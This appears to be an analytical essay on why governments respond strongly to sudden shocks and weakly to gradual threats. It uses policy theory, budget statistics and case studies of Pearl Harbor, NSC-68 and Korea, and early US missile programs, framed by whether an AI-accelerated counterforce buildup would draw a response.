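# Focusing events and gradual threats in national security: would an AI-driven counterforce buildup go unanswered?

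## Why sudden shocks move governments more than slow trends

A focusing event is a sudden, rare event that causes harm or reveals possible harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at nearly the same time. The usual examples from national security are the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957. A gradual threat grows in steps that are each too small to force a decision. Public policy scholars have argued since the 1980s that governments tend to respond strongly to focusing events and weakly to gradual threats, often with little regard for which is more dangerous.

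The pattern matters for nuclear weapons because the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces tends to improve by small steps, such as a more accurate warhead, a better sensor, or a faster way of sorting satellite images. Artificial intelligence could speed up several of those steps at once, and much of the gain would be in software, which satellites cannot photograph. If governments need a shock before they act, rivals might leave such a buildup unanswered until it was too late. But a shock can also provoke a response that is far too large or addresses the wrong danger.

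### What makes an event focusing

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 and used it loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that caught on, and policymakers' personal experiences. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) defined a potential focusing event more narrowly. It is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or shows that harm could come, the harm falls or could fall on a definable place or community, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. The criterion about place suits hurricanes and oil spills, which were among Birkland's cases. A military surprise usually puts a whole country at risk, so students of national security can drop that criterion without losing much.

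Suddenness helps prompt government action for political as well as psychological reasons. A minister who faces an earthquake can say that nobody saw it coming. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes how this shifts blame from human failure to chance, and lists suddenness among the factors that consistently make an event influential. Ministers can't use that excuse for a slow trend, because acting on one in year ten means admitting to nine years of neglect. It also matters that officials and the public learn of the danger at the same time, since officials who learn of it long before anyone else can wait or play it down without political consequences until the news gets out.

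The definition includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw, and many disasters draw little. Birkland found that the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant ten years earlier had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and the politics of nuclear power had already polarized. A danger made of code and data is harder to film than oil on a beach, so a shock may not reveal it.

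### Windows and prepared proposals

Attention to a problem is not enough to change the law. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, 2024) describes Kingdon's larger theory, which has three parallel streams of activity. In the first, problems compete for attention. In the second, specialists inside and outside government work on proposals, sometimes for years before anyone asks for them. In the third, elections, interest groups and the national mood determine what officials have a motive to do. Occasionally there is a short period, which Kingdon called a policy window, when someone can join the three streams. "Policy entrepreneurs" do this by spending time, energy and money to attach a favored proposal to whatever problem has everyone's attention. A focusing event opens a window by drawing attention to a problem. Statistics can do this too, but Kingdon thought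 they often need help from something else to get noticed.

Policy proposals have to exist before the event. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that attention often shifts suddenly to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, and that most windows for policy change close unused. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) also argues that windows close before viable solutions have enough evidence behind them. The policy that follows a shock therefore depends heavily on which proposals were already prepared. If the best-prepared proposal addresses the last decade's danger, it is still the one likely to pass.

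Shocks vary widely in how often they lead to real change. The attacks of September 11, 2001 changed aviation security around the world. American school shootings get onto the political agenda quickly but seldom change the law, because the issue is so divisive that each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research on floods and similar disasters, where single events tended not to open windows for policy change. Those windows opened after several events had accumulated.

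Another reason for caution in applying the theory to nuclear strategy is that few studies using it concern defense. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied Kingdon's framework. Health accounted for 27 percent of them, governance for 25 percent and the environment for 13 percent. Defense and fifteen other fields shared a residual category that made up 19 percent. The researchers also acknowledge a standing criticism that scholars use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on their definitions.

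### A model with a threshold

Kingdon did not quantify any of this, but Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, built a small model that does. They start with friction, the demands of attention, agreement and procedure that keep an institution from responding in proportion to new information. Before a government can act, people have to notice that a decision is due, find the facts, reach agreement, hold hearings and pass statutes.

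In each period a signal S arrives, which stands for how much new danger the world has supplied. The government's response R follows one of two rules:

- R = βS, if the current signal plus the accumulated past signals is greater than C
- R = λβS, otherwise

C is the threshold. β is the amplification, and at β = 1 the government responds in exact proportion to a signal once the total passes the threshold. λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much of that response occurs below the threshold. At λ = 0 the government does nothing until the total passes C, and at λ = 1 there is no friction. In one of their main runs, Jones and Baumgartner used C = 3, λ = 0.4 and β = 1, so the response below the threshold is λS.

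Now feed in a gradual threat that supplies a signal of 0.5 every year.

| Year | Signal | Signals so far | Response | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

For six years the government responds with 0.2 a year and falls behind by a total of 1.8. In year seven the running total passes the threshold of 3, and the government responds in full to that year's signal of 0.5. A single shock of 3.5 passes the threshold by itself and draws a response of 3.5 at once. The slow danger also adds up to 3.5 over the seven years, but the government's response to it totals only 1.7, about half as much.

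Jones and Baumgartner's printed equation adds up whole past signals, but in their text only the unanswered part of each signal carries over. On the second reading, the slow threat accumulates 0.3 a year and crosses the threshold in year ten, by which time the shortfall is 2.7. Under the printed equation, once the threshold is crossed, the government answers each year's new 0.5 in full but never makes up the shortfall. If the backlog counts as part of the signal, as the text suggests, the response in year ten is 3.2, more than six times that year's new danger, and would look like panic to an observer who considered only that year.

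Good news counts as a negative signal and cancels some of the pressure that has built up. In the table, one reassuring year of −0.5 would postpone the full response from year seven to year nine. The model also allows for overreaction. If β is raised to 1.5, the shock of 3.5 produces a response of 5.25.

Jones and Baumgartner ran the model for a million periods with random signals. Given appreciable friction, it always produced long calm stretches and occasional large, sudden changes. But it produced fewer extreme changes than real American budgets show. They think this is probably because the model includes only friction. It leaves out the limits of human attention, and also bandwagons, in which politicians who see change coming push for more than the signal warrants.

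Two other gaps in the model matter more for national security. The model includes how strongly a government responds but not which threat it responds to, so it cannot represent a government that spends the right amount on the wrong danger. It also treats signals as random, although a rival state chooses its steps. A rival that understood the threshold would keep each step small and occasionally provide some good news.

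### What budgets show

The evidence for lurching comes mostly from budgets. Researchers measure it with kurtosis, which captures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from rare extreme values. Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the values' distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3 whatever its width. For yearly budget changes, a higher figure means many years of almost no change (a tall central peak) and a few years of enormous change (fat tails).

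Jones and Baumgartner found that annual changes in US federal outlays from 1800 to 1988 have a kurtosis of about 66 for defense and about 40 for domestic spending. A budget that stayed the same except for random jumps of equal size, up or down, would have a kurtosis of 66 if it jumped on average once in 66 years. Real budgets are messier, but they show a similar pattern of long periods with little change between large jumps.

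Jones and Baumgartner argue that sudden shifts in policy come from governments themselves, not just from sudden changes in the world. If officials weighed many separate indicators of danger and responded to the total, the central limit theorem implies that their responses would be close to normally distributed, however each indicator was distributed. Jones and Baumgartner checked this with 10,000 random values for each of five non-normal indicators. Added up with equal weights, the five gave a kurtosis of 2.94. When one indicator got a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, kurtosis rose to 5.65, so relying heavily on one indicator was enough to fatten the tails. Their real-world example is the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where plenty of information had pointed to abuse but policymakers treated the matter as irrelevant until the photographs came out.

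This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to defense. The theorem requires many inputs of roughly comparable weight, and a world war far outweighs the others. Between 1800 and 1988 the United States fought the Civil War and both world wars, and defense spending jumped each time, as it should have. A kurtosis in the sixties suggests about three big jumps in 188 years, so the figure of 66 is consistent both with a government that ignores slow threats and with one that spends sensibly in a world of rare, enormous wars.

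Comparing institutions gets around part of the difficulty. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, assembled fifteen data sets with 305,486 observations, covering news coverage, congressional hearings, statutes, budgets, elections and the stock market. They ranked the institutions by how hard it is to reach a collective decision in each. The harder the decision, the higher the kurtosis tended to be. Hearings and budgets respond to much the same events, so the more abrupt changes in budgets must come largely from the decision process itself.

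They liken this to an earthquake fault, where friction holds the plates still while the pressure rises. Their example is Social Security, the American public pension. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged reform through the 1940s and commissions recommended it, but Congress passed only two very minor adjustments. Then in 1950 it raised old-age and survivors' benefits by 77 percent. Spending on the program, which had grown 3 percent in the previous fiscal year, grew 25 percent in the next and 37 percent in the one after. No catastrophe prompted the increase, so enough accumulated pressure can produce a sudden change without a focusing event, though in this case it took a decade.

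### Crises that creep

Events and trends are harder to separate in practice than in theory. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a "creeping crisis" as a danger to a society's basic values or vital systems that builds up gradually and in different places. Smaller "precursor events" give early notice of such a crisis, but attention to it varies and the response falls short. Antibiotic resistance and climate change are examples. The danger and the attention it receives both develop over time, but not necessarily together.

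In some cases, governments responded to an event that added almost nothing to the danger. AIDS had been killing Americans for years, but the Reagan administration began to treat the epidemic as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Dutch experts had warned about organized crime for years before gunmen murdered the lawyer Derk Wiersum in Amsterdam in 2019. The day after, politicians professed shock and called for a new approach. Both threats were already well documented, but each now had a victim whom the public knew or would soon know.

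Boin and colleagues also explain why precursor events often fail to prompt action. Once someone has dealt with a small incident, people turn to other things while its cause persists. Sometimes a society recognizes the danger but accepts it because people depend on its source, as they do on cheap antibiotics. That trade-off may be a bad one, but a stronger warning would not necessarily change it.

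COVID-19 drew great attention even though it fit the standard definition of a focusing event poorly. DeLeo and colleagues checked the pandemic against Birkland's criteria. It was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden from an American point of view, it was global rather than local, and American health officials knew of the virus at least a week before the public did. Even so, in their analysis of 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, COVID-19 had a far larger effect on the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* than SARS, Ebola or either of two influenza outbreaks. They conclude that indicators and events lie on a continuum. When cases accumulate within weeks, the public starts to treat the total as one event, and attention jumps at round numbers such as 100,000 deaths.

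Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. All of them dealt with relief, testing, care or keeping existing programs running. None tried to change institutions to prevent the next pandemic, although DeLeo and colleagues were writing early and expected reform to follow. Avian influenza in the 2000s shows that a gradual threat can also prompt reform. Cases accumulated slowly for years without a pandemic, and American policymakers used the time to revise emergency organization and the liability rules for vaccines. These changes were modest, but they were aimed at preparing for a future pandemic.

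### Alarm without an event

Some scholars think the premise is backwards, at least for defense, because the usual failing of security establishments is to exaggerate threats, even without a shock. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, makes this case for the United States. It defines threat inflation as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger. Speakers can do this without lying, by describing the worst case vividly and leaving out how unlikely it is.

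Whether a government responds to a threat depends on who pays and who gains. A new weapon brings large benefits to a military service, its contractors and the districts where the factories are. The cost is spread across all taxpayers, so few people have a reason to organize against it. The beneficiaries also hold most of the information about the threat, since few private citizens can inspect foreign missiles themselves. The same reasoning predicts little action when a response would impose costs on a few people and benefit everyone.

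This contradicts the threshold model less than it first seems to. The chapter concedes that alarmism rarely works because so many people in American government can block a change, which is a form of friction. It also argues that agencies promote threats that suit their existing doctrine and are slow to take up those that would require a new one. Together, these points suggest that familiar dangers will get too much attention, long after they have faded, and unfamiliar ones too little. An air force can readily use news of a rival's missiles to argue for funds, but it is much less obvious which service would base such an argument on the quality of a rival's software.

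The argument is about the United States, which is so safe that its mistakes do it little harm. States with real reason to fear a first strike have less room for policies that are mainly for show, and it would be rash to assume that Russia or China misjudges threats as the United States does.

### Choosing the cases

Books about neglected threats tend to cover the ones that ended in catastrophe, because the catastrophe is why the books were written. Suppose that 5 out of 100 slow threats turn into disasters. A government that ignored all 100 would have been right 95 times, but a historian who studied only the disasters would find that ignoring the warning was a mistake every time. Governments rarely hold inquiries into threats that grew for ten years and then faded, or into shocks that they answered sensibly. A fair test also needs cases like these, including buildups that proved less dangerous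 than people feared, false alarms, and trends that governments dealt with before anything went wrong.

Several such cases involve nuclear forces and share a few terms. Counterforce is the targeting of an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. As long as both rivals have one, neither has much to gain from striking first. Survivability is the likelihood that enough nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate. Governments increase it by hardening missile silos, moving launchers around on trucks and hiding missiles in submarines. A disarming strike is a first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate effectively. Modest gains in counterforce can look like engineering refinements yet greatly reduce survivability. If a country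 has 200 launchers and its rival can destroy each one with a probability of 90 percent, about 20 survive on average. Raising the probability to 95 percent halves that number to about 10, and at 99 percent about 2 survive.

Cases as different as a surprise attack and a slow improvement in missile accuracy become comparable if the same four questions go to each.

1. When was the first warning? A warning is a forecast of danger delivered to people who could act on it, whether or not they do. Hindsight makes this harder than it sounds, since it is easy afterwards to pull the one correct memo out of a pile of wrong ones.
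2. What triggered action? It may have been a focusing event, an indicator that passed some level, a change of government, or pressure that had built up until something gave.
3. How large was the response? Money, forces and laws all count, measured against what the government was doing before.
4. Did it fit the threat? Size and aim are separate matters, as the COVID-19 laws show. A fair answer also has to distinguish between what officials could have known at the time and what later turned out to be true, because a government can prepare reasonably for a danger that never arrives.

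## American rearmament around Pearl Harbor and the Korean War

American rearmament was already about eighteen months old when Japanese aircraft attacked the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on December 7, 1941. The United States entered the Second World War the next day. Although Pearl Harbor is the standard example of a shock that roused a country, the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 is a better one. It is still an odd example, because much of the military spending it prompted went to forces for a possible war with the Soviet Union.

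### Rearmament before Pearl Harbor

The dollar figures below come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment*. The shares are those figures divided by the output figures in DBnomics' *Gross domestic product*.

| Year | Defense spending (billions of dollars) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1.5 | 1.7% |
| 1939 | 1.7 | 1.8% |
| 1940 | 2.8 | 2.7% |
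| 1941 | 15.4 | 11.9% |
| 1942 | 53.5 | 32.2% |
| 1943 | 86.8 | 42.7% |

U.S. military spending in 1941 was five and a half times that of 1940, though only the last three and a half weeks of 1941 came after the attack on Pearl Harbor. By the narrower measure in the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, defense outlays nearly quadrupled, from $1.7 billion in fiscal 1940 to $6.4 billion in fiscal 1941, which ended in June 1941, five months before the attack.

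Even these totals lag behind the turn, because a government pays for a warship over several years. In *Defense News Shocks, 1889–2015*, Ramey (2016) dates such turns by reading periodicals of the time to find out how much the public expected defense to cost after each foreign crisis. She mostly avoided government sources because they came out too late or were known to underestimate the cost.

The growing danger in the 1930s was plain from public events. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the rest of China in 1937, Italy attacked Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. Congress responded by passing Representative Carl Vinson's bills in 1934 and 1938 to start rebuilding the navy. Yet U.S. defense spending was 1.7 percent of GDP in 1933 and 1.8 percent in 1939, so it grew only about as fast as the recovering economy.

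The fall of France ended this. The German invasion of Denmark and Norway in April 1940 had disturbed Washington without seeming fatal. On May 10 Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, and six weeks later France, whose army had been among the most respected in the world, signed an armistice. Two naval laws from that summer show how far Congress moved. The U.S. Congress' *Naval Expansion Act, 14 June 1940* (1940) became law on the day German troops entered Paris and added 167,000 tons of warships to the authorized fleet. The *Naval Expansion Act, 19 July 1940*, usually called the Two-Ocean Navy Act, followed five weeks later and added 1,325,000 tons, nearly eight times as much. It included 385,000 tons of battleships and other capital ships and 200,000 tons of aircraft carriers, and also authorized 15,000 naval aircraft. The National Interest's *Is 2020 Really 1940 for the U.S. Navy?*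 describes the French defeat as the final jolt to a buildup already under way, and notes that the House Naval Affairs Committee sent the bill forward the day after the navy's chief testified.

In September 1940 Congress passed the country's first peacetime draft, which required a year of service. In March 1941 it passed Lend-Lease, which let President Roosevelt supply arms to any country whose defense he judged vital to that of the United States. The first Lend-Lease appropriation was $7 billion, about four times what the United States had spent on its military in 1939.

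The psychology of shocks explains only part of this, because the danger really was much greater in July 1940 than in April. The French defeat removed the main army standing against Germany and put the British fleet at risk. The United States had relied on that fleet to hold the Atlantic while its own was in the Pacific. Even a government with no friction would have spent far more after the defeat. The evidence of friction comes from the years before, when defense spending stayed below 2 percent of GDP.

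### What Pearl Harbor added

The United States had been rearming for eighteen months when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, but it had not entered the war. Congress declared war on Japan the next day with a single dissenting vote, and Germany declared war on the United States three days later. In August, the House had voted 203 to 202 to extend draftees' service beyond one year. After the attack, Congress kept them in service until the end of the war and lifted the rule confining them to the Western Hemisphere and American possessions. The America First Committee, the largest organization campaigning against intervention, dissolved within a week of the attack.

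Pearl Harbor also settled a dispute with industry over converting factories to military production. In 1940 nearly one worker in seven was unemployed and factories ran far below capacity, according to a Macmillan history textbook, so the early buildup could use idle people and machines. A much larger buildup required factories that were making civilian goods. The economic historian Christopher Tassava writes that many executives resisted because they feared losing customers to competitors who kept making consumer goods. An order to the whole industry removes that fear, and in February 1942 the government stopped all production of civilian cars. The president's proposed defense budget for 1943 was $56 billion, compared with $1.6 billion in 1940, according to College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three*.

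The National Bureau of Economic Research's quarterly series *Government Purchases of Goods and Services, Total for United States* allows a rough estimate of how much of the later spending would have happened without the attack on Pearl Harbor. It covers all levels of government, but nearly all of the growth in these years was military. Purchases ran at an annual rate of $16.0 billion in the last quarter of 1940, $33.2 billion in the last quarter of 1941 and $78.4 billion in the last quarter of 1942. If Japan had not attacked and purchases had grown by the same dollar amount in 1942 as in 1941, they would have reached $50.4 billion. If they had instead grown by the same percentage, they would have reached $68.9 billion. On these assumptions, entry into the war accounts for between about a fifth and three-fifths of the increase during 1942.

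The higher share is probably nearer the truth. Another year of doubling would have required converting civilian factories, which executives were resisting. Congress would have had to order the conversion, and it had come within one vote of sending the draftees home. Still, the army and navy had finished an estimate in September 1941, known as the Victory Program, of what it would take to defeat Germany and Japan together, including an army of about 8.8 million men. War might also have come without the attack on Pearl Harbor. American warships were already exchanging fire with German submarines in the Atlantic. Japan also attacked the Philippines, then an American possession, within hours of the raid on Hawaii, so sparing Hawaii alone would not have kept the United States out of the war.

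### Signals, noise and slow threats

The attack exposed a serious failure of warning. American codebreakers could read Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, and Washington predicted most of Japan's diplomatic moves, yet the fleet was at anchor and unprepared. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) explained the failure by distinguishing signals from noise, as intelligence analysts still do. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to what an opponent is about to do, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or conflicting evidence around it. Signals are hard to tell from noise until the event shows which evidence mattered.

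Some intelligence pointed to Hawaii, but other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to *Roberta Wohlstetter*, a History News Network article that summarizes her case. Earlier false alarms made each new warning easier to discount. American planners also had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

An attack can remain unlikely even after a good clue, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of an attack on Hawaii in a given week is 1 in 500, and a certain kind of intercepted message turns up in 80 percent of weeks before an attack and in 5 percent of ordinary weeks. By Bayes' rule, one such message raises the probability of attack only to about 3 percent, because ordinary weeks are so much more common. A second, independent clue of the same quality raises it to about 34 percent. An officer who sounds the alarm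 at the first clue will be wrong about 97 times in 100 and will soon be ignored, but one who waits for the second may run out of time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the analyst's choice between alerting a superior now and waiting for more evidence while the situation changes.

None of this has much to do with mobilizing against a rising power. With perfect warning on December 6, commanders could have sent the fleet to sea and put fighters in the air, but they could not have gained another aircraft carrier. The navy ordered the *Essex*, the first of a new class of carriers, in July 1940, and it entered service on the last day of 1942. While a commander expecting an attack needs to know when and where it will come, and can stand down if it doesn't, a government arming against a rival can act without knowing either. But it has to commit years of spending based on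 a judgment about what the rival might do, and persuade reluctant taxpayers and legislators to support it. Better codebreaking would have helped little with that in the 1930s, when newspapers were already full of evidence of the threat.

By December 1941, the United States was well into rearming against a gradual threat, though it had started late, and it failed to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor. The years before May 1940 are therefore better evidence than Pearl Harbor that governments ignore gradual threats.

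The two kinds of failure share a cause. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed a "poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for familiar dangers instead of likely ones. A navy that expects sabotage or an attack on the Philippines will interpret evidence as pointing to those, and a ministry that expects last decade's weapons will budget for them.

### NSC-68 and the budget ceiling

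The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in late August 1949. President Truman announced it on September 23, and news accounts noted that the Soviets were three years ahead of predictions. In October, Mao Zedong established the People's Republic of China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC 68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* recounts that by February 1950, Senator Joseph McCarthy was claiming that communists had overrun the State Department.

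The Soviet test qualifies as a focusing event because it was sudden, rare and alarming, and the public heard about it within weeks of the government learning of it. It produced an accelerated program to see whether a hydrogen bomb would work, and a study of American objectives and strategy, which Truman told the secretaries of State and Defense to reexamine on January 31, 1950. The terms of reference in the resulting secret paper, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), tie the study to the Soviet atomic bomb and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb.

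*NSC-68* (Drew, 1994) collects the main documents on the policy paper of that name and a lecture by Paul Nitze, who directed its drafting as head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. The policy paper reached Truman in April 1950. It kept the existing aim of containing Soviet power but called for a much faster military buildup. Nitze privately estimated that this would take about $40 billion a year for four or five years, roughly three times the existing budget. The policy paper gave no figure; Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, wanted the government to settle the policy before arguing about the cost.

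The main obstacle was cost. In 1948 Truman had spoken of cutting the defense budget to between $5 billion and $7 billion, and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, had promised to hold it to $13 billion. Johnson suspected the State Department and the military services of conspiring to break his ceiling, and ordered that all contact between them go through his office. The senior officers who worked on the paper were so used to the ceiling that at first they asked only for a few more air groups and ships and a couple of divisions. Nitze recalled that they could not imagine an increase of more than $5 billion. Johnson eventually signed the paper because Acheson, the three service secretaries and the Joint Chiefs of Staff already had.

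On April 12, 1950, Truman sent NSC-68 back and asked what programs it involved and what they would cost. Ten weeks later, the ceiling on defense spending was still in place. The Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China had both occurred in the fiscal year that ended that June. Defense outlays for that year were $13.7 billion, up from $13.2 billion the year before, according to the *Historical Tables* of the U.S. Government Printing Office.

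### How a war in Korea paid for a buildup against the Soviet Union

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. The table below uses the same two series as the earlier table. Its dollar figures are well above the $13 billion that Truman's officials were arguing over, partly because the Bureau of Economic Analysis also counts the yearly depreciation of weapons and bases left over from World War II.

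| Year | Defense spending (billions of dollars) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 22.3 | 8.2% |
| 1950 | 22.6 | 7.6% |
| 1951 | 43.7 | 12.6% |
| 1952 | 57.4 | 15.6% |
| 1953 | 61.1 | 15.7% |

On September 30 Truman approved the conclusions of NSC-68 but put off a decision on its first cost estimates. In November Chinese troops drove American and allied forces back from North Korea's border with China. Johnson's successor and the Joint Chiefs then decided to speed up the buildup by two years. Truman approved a four-year program on December 14 and declared a national emergency two days later. Drew puts the defense budget Truman eventually endorsed for fiscal 1951 at $48.2 billion. Reaching that level took both the North Korean invasion and the Chinese intervention, and the larger sums came after the Chinese intervened.

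Washington stationed more American troops in Germany and enlarged the strategic bomber force because it saw the North Korean invasion as Moscow's doing and possibly the first move in a wider offensive. The North Korean army alone would not have justified either step. Truman's September directive therefore aimed to strengthen conventional forces for Korea and similar emergencies elsewhere, strengthen nuclear forces, and help allies, especially in Europe. Over the next year the North Atlantic Treaty, until then mostly a political promise, gained additional American divisions and a command structure under General Dwight Eisenhower.

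The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* estimates that the fighting in Korea cost 4.2 percent of GDP in 1952, when all defense spending came to 13.2 percent. Defense spending had been 5.0 percent of GDP in fiscal 1950, so by this estimate the war itself explains about half of the increase. The estimate depends on the report's method, which draws a trend line from average spending in the three years before the war to the average in the three years after, and counts only spending above that line as war cost. The method therefore attributes any lasting buildup to something other than Korea. The buildup did last, and three years after the truce of July 1953, defense spending was still 10.0 percent of GDP, twice the prewar share.

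An event can lead a government to fund a response to a different threat from the one the event revealed. Three things made this possible in 1950. Officials could name the Soviet Union as the sponsor of both dangers. They had a written plan and were already working out its cost, which is the preparation they needed according to Kingdon's theory of policy windows. And most of what they wanted to buy, such as divisions, ships and aircraft, was useful against both dangers. Similarly, in 1940, a German victory on land in Europe led Congress to authorize a fleet that did much of its fighting against Japan.

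This is only partly good news for anyone worried about a slow threat. A shock from elsewhere can bring in funding for the response to that threat, but nobody can choose when the shock comes, and it creates demands of its own. A plan for a danger with no plausible link to Korea would probably have lost funding to the war.

### What would have happened without Korea

Few cases isolate the effect of an event as well as the outbreak of the Korean War. Truman received NSC 68, which called for a military buildup against the Soviet Union, in April 1950, but he had not raised the defense budget by the time North Korea invaded the South in June. Within six months of the invasion, he had approved defense spending several times the old ceiling. Acheson later said that Korea had saved those who wanted the buildup.

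Some increase would probably have come anyway. The Joint Chiefs had endorsed the paper, and Leon Keyserling, the acting chairman of Truman's Council of Economic Advisers, had agreed with Nitze that the economy could sustain $40 billion a year if the government raised taxes and controlled scarce materials. The best guide to the size of the increase is what the services requested when they thought money was short. A rise of $5 billion, the most the officers could at first imagine, would have meant a budget of about $18 billion, the amount that James Forrestal, Johnson's predecessor, had wanted. Time's *Background For War*, written a few months into the fighting, complained that the country was now suffering for its earlier thrift. According to Time, Forrestal's budget would have bought 420 combatant ships, but the navy actually had 245. By then the Pentagon's planners were raising their targets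 almost weekly, and people in Washington were talking of more than $50 billion a year.

A skeptic could say that the invasion of South Korea, like the fall of France, revealed something new about the threat. Communist forces had crossed a border in large numbers, and documents from Soviet archives later confirmed that Stalin had approved the plan. The invasion justified a larger budget than May's, but it is harder to argue that it justified more than tripling it, unless the old budget had already been far too small. Nitze believed that it had been, and that the invasion merely let the government respond to a danger it had underestimated since at least the Soviet atomic test.

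### What NSC-68 got wrong

Whether the response fit the threat depends on how accurately the paper described the Soviet Union, and its description of the Soviet army was poor. The paper relied on intelligence that credited the Soviet Union with some 175 combat-capable divisions. Analysts later found that a third of these were at full strength, a third were at half strength, and the rest were little more than skeleton staffs. Together they had the manpower of around 90 full divisions, about half the original estimate. That was still larger than anything the Western allies had in Europe, so the error exaggerated a real imbalance.

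NSC-68's forecast of Soviet nuclear strength was more accurate than its reputation suggests. It named 1954 as the year when the Soviet Union, if the United States did nothing more, would have enough bombs and aircraft to inflict extensive damage and so deter an American nuclear attack. Critics have often accused it of predicting a war that year, which Nitze denied. NSC-68 expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, and later estimates put the number at around 150. Its forecast was less accurate about aircraft. In 1954 the Soviet air force still depended on a copy of an American wartime bomber, which could reach most of the United States only on a one-way flight.

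The drafters never agreed about Soviet intentions. Charles Bohlen, one of the government's leading Soviet specialists, thought the Kremlin cared most about keeping power at home, then about controlling its satellites, and only third about spreading communism further. George Kennan, who had first proposed containment, also thought the drafts overstated the Soviet appetite for expansion. Nitze changed the wording but satisfied neither. If they were right, the paper recommended too much military force for a largely political problem. The wider offensive that Washington feared in 1950 never came, but this doesn't settle who was right, because the buildup may have deterred Soviet leaders, or they may never have planned to attack.

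The paper was also written to persuade. Acheson recalled that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into a decision, and admitted that he and his colleagues had made their points "clearer than truth". Nitze objected that he had written a classified assessment for the president, but at the time he told his colleagues that they needed "a gospel which lends itself to preaching". They brought in prominent citizens to help turn the paper into short, plain sentences for speeches. Officials who had spent months trying to raise the $13 billion ceiling on defense spending had little reason to ask how many of the 175 Soviet divisions were at full strength.

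## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1954–1961

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on October 4, 1957. By then the United States had been working urgently on long-range missiles for more than three years, on the advice of scientists and with little public alarm. Sputnik led the government to expand this effort. It also helped convince many Americans, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles and pulling away, a belief that lasted until 1961.

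### Speeding up on scientists' advice

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, carries a nuclear warhead about 5,500 miles in roughly half an hour. For several years after the Second World War, the U.S. Air Force did little more than study the idea, because atomic bombs were too heavy for a rocket of practical size and too weak to make up for poor aim. The hydrogen bomb solved both problems. A bomb's blast radius grows with the cube root of its explosive yield, so a one-megaton warhead can miss by 3.7 times as much as a 20-kiloton bomb and still destroy the same target. By 1953 American designers could also see how to make such a warhead light enough for a practical rocket.

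That year Trevor Gardner, an air force official, assembled a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann to work out what this meant for missiles. The committee, code-named Teapot, concluded on February 10, 1954 that the United States could have its first ICBMs within five or six years if the air force gave the project enough money and priority and relaxed its specifications. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964), Gardner submitted a plan within a month, the air force chief of staff approved the speed-up within six weeks, and by July a new office in California was running the program under Brigadier General Bernard Schriever.

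Schriever (1958), in *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program*, recalled that the air force was "energized by technology and not by intelligence data". This slightly oversimplifies, since the National Park Service traces the committee's work, and a parallel study at the research organization RAND, partly to the Soviet hydrogen bomb test of August 1953. But the test had not produced a public demand for missiles, and the scientists had no proof that a Soviet ICBM was close.

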